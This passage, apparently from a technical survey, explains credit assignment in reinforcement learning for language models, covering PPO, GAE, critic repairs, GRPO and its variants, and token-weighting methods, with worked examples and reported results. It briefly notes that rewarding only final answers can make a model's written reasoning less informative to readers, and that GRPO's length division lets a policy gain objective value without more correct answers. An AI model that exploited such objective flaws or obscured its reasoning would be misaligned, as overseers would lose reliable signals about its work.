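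A low $\lambda$ works well only if the critic is accurate. Suppose the critic misses C's mistake and predicts 0.9 after 17 × 4 = 58, as if the product were correct. With $\lambda$ = 0, C's steps get +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9, so the update makes the false product more likely and puts the blame on the correct addition. More samples do not help, because the false product gets +0.3 every time. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, the steps get −0.427, −0.555 and −0.9. The addition still gets too much blame, but the false product now becomes less likely because its credit also depends on the actual outcome.

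The same calculation applies to a reward model's scores. If the critic predicts 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 before A's three steps, the rewards of −0.02, +0.01 and 2.07 produce errors of 0.18, 0.61 and 0.27. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, the advantages are 1.00, 0.87 and 0.27.

### When a token stops receiving gradient

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers take several gradient steps on each batch. In the PPO baseline of Yue and colleagues, a batch held 8,192 answers and each step used 512 of them, which makes 16 steps for one pass. PPO tracks how far the policy has moved from the one that produced the answers, using the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the program sampled it:

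$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

It then maximises the *clipped objective*

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest limit. At the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the advantage times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, exactly as in the previous section. Later, a token's gradient depends on its ratio and on the sign of its advantage:

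| | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio within the range | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient | gradient | none |
| Negative advantage | none | gradient | gradient |

In the earlier example, a single step raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.324, a ratio of 1.08. With the common setting $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a positive advantage stops affecting the update once the probability passes 0.36, and a negative one once it falls below 0.24. If updates for other tokens have pushed a token with a positive advantage below 0.24, it still receives a gradient that can raise its probability again. This asymmetry comes from taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

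Clipping stops a token's own term in the objective from pushing its probability further outside the clipping range, but updates for other tokens can still move it further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a computationally light approximation to methods that explicitly limit the size of each policy change.

Clipping also affects credit. A token with an advantage of +0.475 gains probability faster than one with an advantage of +0.1, but both lose their gradient at the same ratio of 1.2. Rare tokens have little room in absolute terms, since a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28 to let unlikely but useful tokens gain probability faster, and left the lower limit at 0.8 so that other tokens would not become easier to suppress.

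### Why critics fail on long answers

Clipping limits how far an update can go, but it doesn't correct a wrong advantage. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance showed that wrong advantages can make a model worse. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, with two common settings, $\lambda$ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The verifier gave +1 or −1 for the final answer regardless of length, so the cause had to lie in how the program turned those rewards into credit.

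Part of the cause was the critic's starting point. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the answer gets longer, whatever the answer contains. Each rise counts as a positive temporal-difference error. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, a token far from the end receives up to 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 in undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found that advantages were biased upwards more for earlier tokens. They argue that this favours early tokens and so shortens answers. They give limited support for that last step, but the shortening disappeared when they corrected the critic's starting point.

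The other cause was that most tokens are far from the final reward. The small example applied $\lambda$ per step, but in practice it applies per token. The weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token, so 100 tokens before the end it is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. In a solution of 10,000 tokens, nearly all the credit therefore comes from the critic's predictions, even though a verifier provides the final reward. Standard PPO also uses $\lambda$ to compute the critic's targets, setting $G_t = \hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$. For early tokens, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, so its mistakes feed back into its training.

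Yuan and colleagues made two repairs and called the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. The first, *value pretraining*, keeps the policy fixed at the start and trains the critic on the actual outcomes of the policy's answers. The critic's loss fell quickly as its predictions reached the right range, then more slowly as it learned to tell good prefixes from bad ones. The length of pretraining affected accuracy on AIME problems, which after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

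The second repair, *decoupled GAE*, uses $\lambda$ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches every prefix without decaying, and a $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy's advantages, to limit noise. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, and GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%.

A further experiment tests the role of $\lambda$ directly. With the critic's targets fixed at $\lambda$ = 1, the policy's setting gave these AIME results:

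| $\lambda$ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

At $\lambda$ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, the result was worse than GRPO's. The critic helped when the program used it to decide which part of an answer deserved credit. *VAPO* reports something similar about Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier system that had a critic but used full outcomes instead of generalized advantage estimation, and did no better than critic-free methods.

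With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. But the two scored nearly the same on programming contests, and GRPO was slightly ahead on graduate-level science questions, with 49.4% against 48.8%. Most of the training problems were mathematical, so these results do not show that better credit assignment improves reasoning in general.

*VAPO*, from the same company a month later, keeps both repairs and makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the answer:

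$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.8$ for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage effectively covers about $1/(1-\lambda)$ future tokens, which the formula fixes at 5% of the answer's length. Very little of the final reward reaches the first token directly, since its weight there is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, however long the answer is. Credit for most tokens still depends on the critic, but that credit now reflects a longer stretch of reasoning.

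Yue and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| *VAPO* without value pretraining | 11% |
| *VAPO* without decoupled GAE | 33% |
| *VAPO* without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| *VAPO* without the higher upper clip limit | 46% |
| *VAPO* without equal weight for all tokens in a batch | 53% |
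| *VAPO* without an extra imitation loss on correct answers | 54% |
| *VAPO* without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |
| *VAPO* in full | 60% |

The three changes to the critic and to $\lambda$ matter most. Without value pretraining, the critic-based method collapses much as ordinary PPO does, even with all the other improvements. Three full runs peaked at 60% to 61%, so the result looks repeatable.

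The comparison with critic-free training is less clear. DAPO, a strong critic-free method, reached 50% on the same base model, but *VAPO* differs from it in more than the critic. For example, *VAPO* also imitates correct answers. No run removed only the critic, and the individual losses can't be added up to apportion the gain, because they total 123 points, more than twice the improvement over PPO. Comparing VC-PPO with GRPO isolates the critic better, since Yuan and colleagues ran both in the same setting.

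*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the critic's accuracy and the choice of $\lambda$ among the open problems. Final test scores do not measure the critic's accuracy, because a policy can improve even when its critic is wrong about many individual steps. Zhang therefore treats a critic's output as a proxy for credit until someone has checked it against actual continuations. VinePPO, covered in a later section, did this by resampling.

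### Tracking the chance of success without a critic

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate the value of every prefix without training a critic, on problems whose correct answer is known. Their method treats each token as evidence about whether the answer will end right. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a token are the odds before it multiplied by

$$b_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{answer ends right})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{answer ends wrong})}.$$

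In the running example, the odds after the first step are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The correct product raises them to 9, a factor of 6, and the false product lowers them to 0.11, a factor of 0.074.

The program estimates both probabilities in this fraction. For the numerator, it uses the probability the policy gives the token when the prompt includes the correct answer. For the denominator, it uses the token's probability without the answer in the prompt. This takes one extra pass of each rollout through the model. The starting value comes from the share of correct answers among several rollouts for the same prompt.

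The lower approximation is rough, as the running example shows. The token's ordinary probability covers right and wrong endings together. Even with a perfect estimate of the upper probability, the factors would be 1.5 and 0.17 instead of 6 and 0.074, and the estimated chances of success 0.69 and 0.20 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The direction is right, but the changes are too small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is largest when the chance of success is near one half. Their approximate formula for the advantage,

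$$A_t \approx V_t(1 - V_t) \log b_t,$$

gives the most weight to exactly those positions and little to tokens written after success or failure is nearly certain.

The method then replaces the sign of each advantage with the sign of the whole answer's verdict. With exact values, C's steps would go from +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1 to −0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, before a final normalisation across the group. C's good first step is still penalised, though less than the mistake. Without this sign change, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the reward began to decline after about 150 training steps. Tokens in wrong solutions had been getting positive credit when they merely resembled the correct answer.

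Those results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. When a frozen model with 32 billion parameters computed the probabilities instead, accuracy rose to 51.3%, though part of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. On another set of maths problems, the method beat GRPO by 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and by 10.8 points for those above 1,024. This fits the idea that uniform credit does more harm in longer answers, but even the longest group starts far below the 10,000 or more tokens needed to solve a hard competition problem. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with a repaired critic such as *VAPO*'s.

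### Value estimates already inside the model

A language model may contain much of what a critic has to learn. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a *probe*, a small network that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. When they removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, its accuracy stayed roughly constant even with fewer than 1% of the layer's hidden units left.

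Before the model began its answer, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across four models and two benchmarks. The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average of 0.67 is modest, since question length alone reached 0.62. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

Ranking questions requires only the value of the prompt, but assigning credit within an answer requires knowing how the value changes as the answer proceeds. Xu and colleagues resampled continuations at each paragraph break to estimate the change in the chance of success, then trained a second probe to predict that change. A small share of units was enough for this probe too. However, they kept only changes larger than 0.3 in both training and testing. In the running example, that threshold would include C's false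 product but exclude its good first step.

To test whether the second probe was useful, they let it choose among four candidate paragraphs at each point in a solution. Averaged over three models, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. They also switched off the 1% of units most important to the first probe, in one early layer at a time. Average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while switching off random units barely changed it. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected units may just have unusually large activations, in which case removing them would do damage regardless of what they encode.

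These findings make it plausible that a critic built from a language model needs only brief pretraining, as in VC-PPO, because the language model already contains useful information. Xu and colleagues did not use their probes to assign credit during reinforcement learning, where the policy's internal activations would change with every update.

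## Credit from comparing several answers to one prompt

A critic estimates the value of every prefix, but it takes up memory and needs careful training, as PPO's collapse on long answers showed. Other methods avoid using a critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the others'. This comparison estimates only the value of the prompt, so these methods use uniform credit.

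### Leaving out an answer's own reward

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to training on human preferences. They credit the method to Kool and colleagues (2019). It samples $k$ answers, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

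For the question 17 × 24, the verifier gives answers A, B, C and D rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. That average is 1/3 for A, so A's advantage is +0.667, and 2/3 for C, so C's advantage is −0.667.

An answer's own reward stays out of its baseline because a baseline must not depend on the sampled tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that leaving it out keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Subtracting the average $\bar{R}$ of all $k$ rewards does little harm, though, since

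$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{k-1}{k}\, \hat{A}_i.$$

The expected gradient keeps its direction and only becomes smaller, by a quarter for four answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a critic is unnecessary here. A reward model judges only finished answers, so they treat the whole answer as one action and the prompt as the only state. A critic is usually added to reduce variance, but they think variance matters less for a language model than for a policy that starts from random weights, because pretraining has already concentrated probability on a few tokens at each position. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue data with PPO, the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. A basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and models, and RLOO also beat PPO on all of them.

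Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for long mathematical solutions, where $\lambda = 1$ gave the lowest accuracy of the four settings they tried. This may be because value pretraining had made their critic accurate enough for a lower $\lambda$ to help. Their solutions were also far longer than a typical dialogue reply.

### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of PPO without a critic. It justifies the removal partly by the critic's size and partly by the difficulty of training a critic to be accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

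$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In the running example, the verifier's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Answer | Verifier | RLOO | GRPO | Reward model | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.667 | +1 | 2.1 | +1.47 | +1.26 |
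| B | 1 | +0.667 | +1 | 1.5 | +0.67 | +0.57 |
| C | 0 | −0.667 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| D | 0 | −0.667 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.60 | −1.37 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ inside the standard deviation would turn the verifier's ±1 into ±0.87.

Adding 10 to all the scores or doubling them does not change GRPO's advantages. This suits a reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. But GRPO preserves the relative distances between the scores, including any errors in them. For example, D gets three times as much blame as C, although both answers are wrong.

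The full objective adds PPO's clipping and a KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big) - \beta \Big( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 \Big) \Big].$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and the probabilities in the last bracket are those of the current token. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts it from the objective, so the penalty does not affect GRPO's advantages. This form of the penalty is never negative: it is 0.19 for a token that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference does, and 0.31 for one that it makes half as probable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty.

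*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, although developers often pair GRPO with a verifier. The training program sampled 64 answers per question and took one gradient step per batch, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ was 1 and clipping had no effect. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

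### Why uniform credit still learns

With the verifier's rewards, GRPO gives each of C's steps −1, the correct product as much as the false one. Training still works because the update adds up the contributions of all the answers. Write $\psi_i$ for the direction in the weights that makes answer $i$ more probable, summed over its tokens. If a share $p$ of the group passes, then before the division by the standard deviation

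$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar{R})\, \psi_i = p(1-p)\big(\bar{\psi}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{\psi}_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where the bars on the right denote averages over the passing and the failing answers. The update moves the policy toward the average passing answer and away from the average failing one, and whatever the two have in common cancels.

All four answers begin with the product 340, so its credit cancels. The product 68 occurs in both passing answers and one of the two failing answers, so its net credit is positive. The product 58 occurs only in C, which failed, so its net credit is negative. The correct product, 68, therefore gets more credit than the incorrect 58, even though no one graded the steps.

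The drawback is that a step's credit varies widely from answer to answer. The first step's credit, which the first section showed averages +0.1 in the long run, has a standard deviation of 0.49 per answer, so about 100 answers containing the step are needed for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

Uniform credit also applies to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so a reward on the answer changes that reasoning too and can make it less informative to readers.

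### Step-level credit from shared beginnings

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, worked out the cancellation exactly for answers that begin with the same tokens. If several answers are identical up to and including some token, that token has the same gradient in each of them, so its total update depends only on the sum of their advantages, which is the number of answers times their average advantage. GRPO therefore makes the same update as a method that scores each shared run of tokens with the average reward of the answers containing it.

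Suppose that the four answers use identical wording wherever their arithmetic agrees. GRPO's update is then the same as if the steps had these advantages:

| Step | Found in | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | A, B, D | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | C | 0 | −1 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | A, B | 1 | +1 |
| 340 + 68 = 418 | D | 0 | −1 |
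| 340 + 58 = 398 | C | 0 | −1 |

The average reward in the third column estimates the value of the prefix that ends with the step, and the advantage compares this value with the value of the prompt. The advantage doesn't measure the change that the step caused, so C's last step gets −1 even though it adds correctly. After the point where an answer differs from all the others, each of its estimates is based on a single outcome.

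The proof assumes one gradient step per batch and equal weight for all tokens in the group. To see how often answers overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. Answers shared beginnings in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups with six answers, and in all 1,100 groups with 36. The overlap grew during training, as the policy's answers became more alike. But a stock opening phrase is enough to count as overlap. In the running example, A and B do the same arithmetic in different words, so their shared stretch would end at the first word that differs.

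Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the objective. A shared stretch counts once for every answer that contains it, so a good answer can be penalized for sharing text with worse ones. In their example, three of six answers share a beginning and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The shared beginning gets an advantage of −0.22, counted three times, although it leads to the best answer in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it.

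Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. Counting a stretch each time it occurs makes the estimate match the gradient of the average reward, and this beginning does lead to below-average results under the current policy. The division gives up that match to get more exploration. In a small artificial task where a single path earned the top reward and its neighbours earned negative rewards, GRPO followed the best path in 0% to 40% of the final attempts, depending on the setting, and λ-GRPO did so in 36% to 75%.

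On real mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty averaged 48.4% across five benchmarks with GRPO and 55.8% with λ-GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 53.9% and 57.4%. The model had scored 51.8% before this training, so part of the larger gain arises because GRPO without the penalty made the model worse. For a small Llama model, λ-GRPO averaged 1.6 points higher than GRPO without the penalty and slightly lower with it.

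Mishra and colleagues emphasise that GRPO provides no credit within an answer. The two accounts are compatible, because the advantage is the same throughout each answer but the summed update varies across steps. They also computed the *effective rank* of the gradients $\hat{A}_i \psi_i$ of the individual answers in a group, which measures how many independent directions the gradients span. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and $n$ if they spread equally over $n$ directions. For a 4-billion-parameter model training on GSM8K, the effective rank stayed near 2 with groups of two, four and eight answers. They conclude that extra answers make the estimate more precise but add few new directions, perhaps because answers to the same prompt share much of their wording.

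The evidence for this is limited. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and only the group of eight leaves much room for a higher rank, since two gradients can't span more than two directions. Larger groups also learned faster in the same experiment, so a low rank doesn't show that they are wasteful.

### How the loss weights prompts and answers

GRPO's objective contains two divisions that also affect credit. One is the division by the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of $p$, a right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$:

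| Pass rate in the group | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1/2 | +1 | −1 |
| 7/8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, a problem discussed in the section on pass-or-fail verifiers.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts gain weight relative to the rest. The division changes the factor in front of $\bar{\psi}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{\psi}_{\text{fail}}$ from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both factors are largest at $p = 1/2$, so prompts with that pass rate still have the most weight. The division raises the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 1/8 from 44% to 66% of theirs.

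For large groups, the expected update for a prompt becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta V(x)}{\sqrt{V(x)(1-V(x))}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2 \arcsin \sqrt{V(x)},$$

where $V(x)$ is the chance of passing. GRPO thus raises a stretched version of the pass rate, much as fine-tuning on one passing answer per prompt raises its logarithm. This fits a proof by Davis and Recht (2025), cited by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, that popular algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards all climb some increasing function of the pass rate.

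With a reward model, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Suppose four answers score 2.11, 2.10, 2.10 and 2.09. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so the best and worst answers get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. These are larger in magnitude than the advantages of A and D, whose scores differ by 2.3, even though a gap of 0.02 may be noise.

The other division is by the length $L_i$ of the answer. Each token's advantage shrinks in proportion to the length of the answer it belongs to. On average, this update follows the gradient of

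$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R - b}{L}\Big]$$

with the baseline $b$ held fixed. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer contributes +0.005 if it has 100 tokens and +0.0005 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer contributes −0.005 or −0.0005. The policy can therefore improve this quantity by making its right answers shorter and its wrong answers longer, without getting any more answers right.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which removes both divisions. This leaves an advantage of $R_i - \bar{R}$, which is RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(k-1)/k$. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward had nearly levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but stopped under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's, with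 similar accuracy.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its answers grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. The experiment suggests that the objective caused only some of this growth, since answers also grew under Dr. GRPO.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone, as one would expect if the reduced penalty on long wrong answers causes the growth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length outside GRPO, in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. Another remedy, from the critic-free method DAPO, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has equal weight.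 Sullivan and Koller describe this as the standard GRPO loss in widely used training software.

### One ratio for the whole answer

When a program takes several gradient steps on a batch, GRPO clips each token's ratio separately, as PPO does. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced these ratios with a single one for the whole answer, because GRPO often caused irreversible collapse when training very large models. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

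$$s_i = \Big( \prod_{t=1}^{L_i} \rho_{i,t} \Big)^{1/L_i}.$$

If one token in a 1,000-token answer with a positive advantage becomes 50% more probable and the others do not change, GRPO with $\epsilon$ = 0.2 stops giving that token a gradient but continues to give one to the others. In GSPO, the answer's ratio $s_i$ is $1.5^{1/1000} \approx 1.0004$, so the single token makes almost no difference. GSPO's clipping range must therefore be much narrower than 0.2 to have any effect. Once $s_i$ passes the limit in the direction of the advantage, the whole answer stops contributing to the gradient.

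GSPO makes credit even more uniform than GRPO does, because it multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same ratio, $s_i$, while GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating an entire line of reasoning as one unit. GSPO also keeps the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes. A variant called GSPO-token allows a different advantage for each token. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, notes that this variant gives the same numerical results as GSPO when the advantages are equal.

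Zheng and colleagues report better results and more stable training than with GRPO, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token. The improvement may come from the clipping rather than the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two ways of training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Both clipped by answer, but only one multiplied the gradient by $s_i$, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

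Qwen, Alibaba's model team, credited GSPO in 2025 with improvements in its latest Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. Research on agents in 2026 has also adopted it. *ACLArena* uses GSPO at every stage of training agents on a series of tasks, on the grounds that errors in token ratios can build up over long attempts, and *Glasseek* bases its objective on GSPO. Both are research recipes, so they do not show which estimator is most common among the open-weight models of 2026.

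### Updating only some tokens

Uniform credit already concentrates the update at positions where the policy is uncertain. The gradient on a drawn token's logit is its advantage times one minus its probability, so a nearly certain token barely changes. If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average squared size of the logit gradient at an advantage of 1 is 0.62. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.04.

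Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by *entropy*,

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

which is 1.03 for the first set of probabilities and 0.11 for the second. As Akgül and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains from reinforcement learning are concentrated at high-entropy tokens, where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. Training on these tokens alone worked as well as training on all of them.

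Akgül and colleagues then measured how much training changes a model's choice of tokens. They used four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with GRPO or PPO. The base models answered 500 competition problems, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in these answers, the researchers checked which token was most probable under the trained model. It differed from the base model's choice at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's top token was almost always among the base model's five most probable, and the average entropy was about 8 to 13 times that at the other positions.

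They also corrected the base model's output during generation, inserting the trained model's token wherever the two models' tokens differed. Accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly. This was inevitable, because when generation always takes the most probable token, correcting every difference reproduces the trained model's answer.

A more informative experiment inserted the trained model's tokens only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2, which affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair, came close for another and recovered a substantial part of the gain for the other two. Entropy is thus a good guide to where the important differences are. The experiment does not show that training needs to give credit only there, because the models had learned from updates on all tokens, and the 1% to 4% excludes changes in probability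 that leave the most probable token the same.

Akgül and colleagues built ReasonMaxxer to test selective training directly. It samples a few hundred answers from the base model, keeps only problems with both right and wrong answers, and applies an advantage-weighted loss at high-entropy positions while keeping the other positions close to the base model. They report that it matches or exceeds models trained with full reinforcement learning at about a thousandth of the cost. They compared it with public models that other teams had trained on their own data, so the result does not isolate the effect of choosing tokens.

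A token can have high entropy without affecting the result. For example, a model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when either would lead to the same answer. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead weight each token by its influence on the model's final answer. The precise version of their method, OAR, replaces one token at a time with a blank and computes the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the final answer before and after. A version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to all the token embeddings and estimates each token's influence with one backward pass.

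OAR rescales the influence scores of an answer's tokens to run from 0 to 1 and converts each score $I$ into a weight:

$$\omega(I) = \begin{cases} I/\tau & \text{if } I < \tau, \\[4pt] 1 + \beta\, \dfrac{I - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } I \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets the size of the boost. The program then rescales the weights so that they average 1, as in the method of Hu and colleagues.

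Answer C shows a limitation of these weights, which reflect influence on the final answer rather than responsibility for the error. Suppose it consists of a filler word with a score of 0.2, the correct product 340 with 0.7 and the false product 58 with 1. With $\tau$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 2, the weights are 0.5, 2 and 3, or 0.27, 1.09 and 1.64 after rescaling. The answer's advantage is −1, so compared with uniform credit, the filler word rightly gets much less blame and the false product more. But the correct product also gets slightly more blame, −1.09 instead of −1, because the final sum depends on it too.

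Li and colleagues tested whether their scores find important tokens in correct solutions. They replaced single tokens with the model's second choice, let the model continue, and noted the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong. Both versions of OAR ranked more of these tokens near the top than entropy did. The test does not cover wrong solutions, where finding the error is the harder part of credit assignment.

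They also trained two models with 7 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over five mathematical benchmarks, counting both single attempts and, on the contest problems, success within 32 attempts:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GRPO with random token weights | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 52.5% | 57.9% |
| OAR, cheap version | 53.2% | 59.2% |
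| OAR, precise version | 53.7% | 59.5% |

Random weights made little difference, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain. The entropy bonus, which raises the advantage of uncertain tokens even in wrong answers, helped less than OAR. In the update phase, the faster version took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO, and the precise version took 4.2 times as long. *GRAIL* (2026), a related method that also derives token weights from gradients, treats delimiters and the end-of-answer marker specially.

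OAR's gains depend on the threshold $\tau$. On the MATH problems, GRPO scored 75.8% with the first model, and the version of OAR that needs less compute scored 78.1% with $\tau$ = 0.3 but 74.2% with $\tau$ = 0.7. When this version increased the weight of influential tokens without reducing the weight of the others, accuracy fell to 61.3% and training became unstable. Answers in these runs had at most 1,024 tokens, so the runs didn't test OAR on the long solutions in which uniform credit is noisiest.

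## Dividing a reward model's score among tokens

A reward model processes every token of an answer to score it, so it computes much more than the single number that PPO and GRPO use. Several methods extract a reward for each token from this computation, although the reward model learned only from comparisons of whole answers. A related method takes token rewards from a policy trained on the same kind of comparisons. In each case, PPO then trains on the token rewards, either in addition to the final score or instead of it.

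New rewards could change what the policy learns to do. The methods therefore appeal to a theorem about which changes are safe.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the theorem in 1999, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues recount in *From r to Q* (2024). Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the *potential*, and add its change to the reward at each step:

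$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

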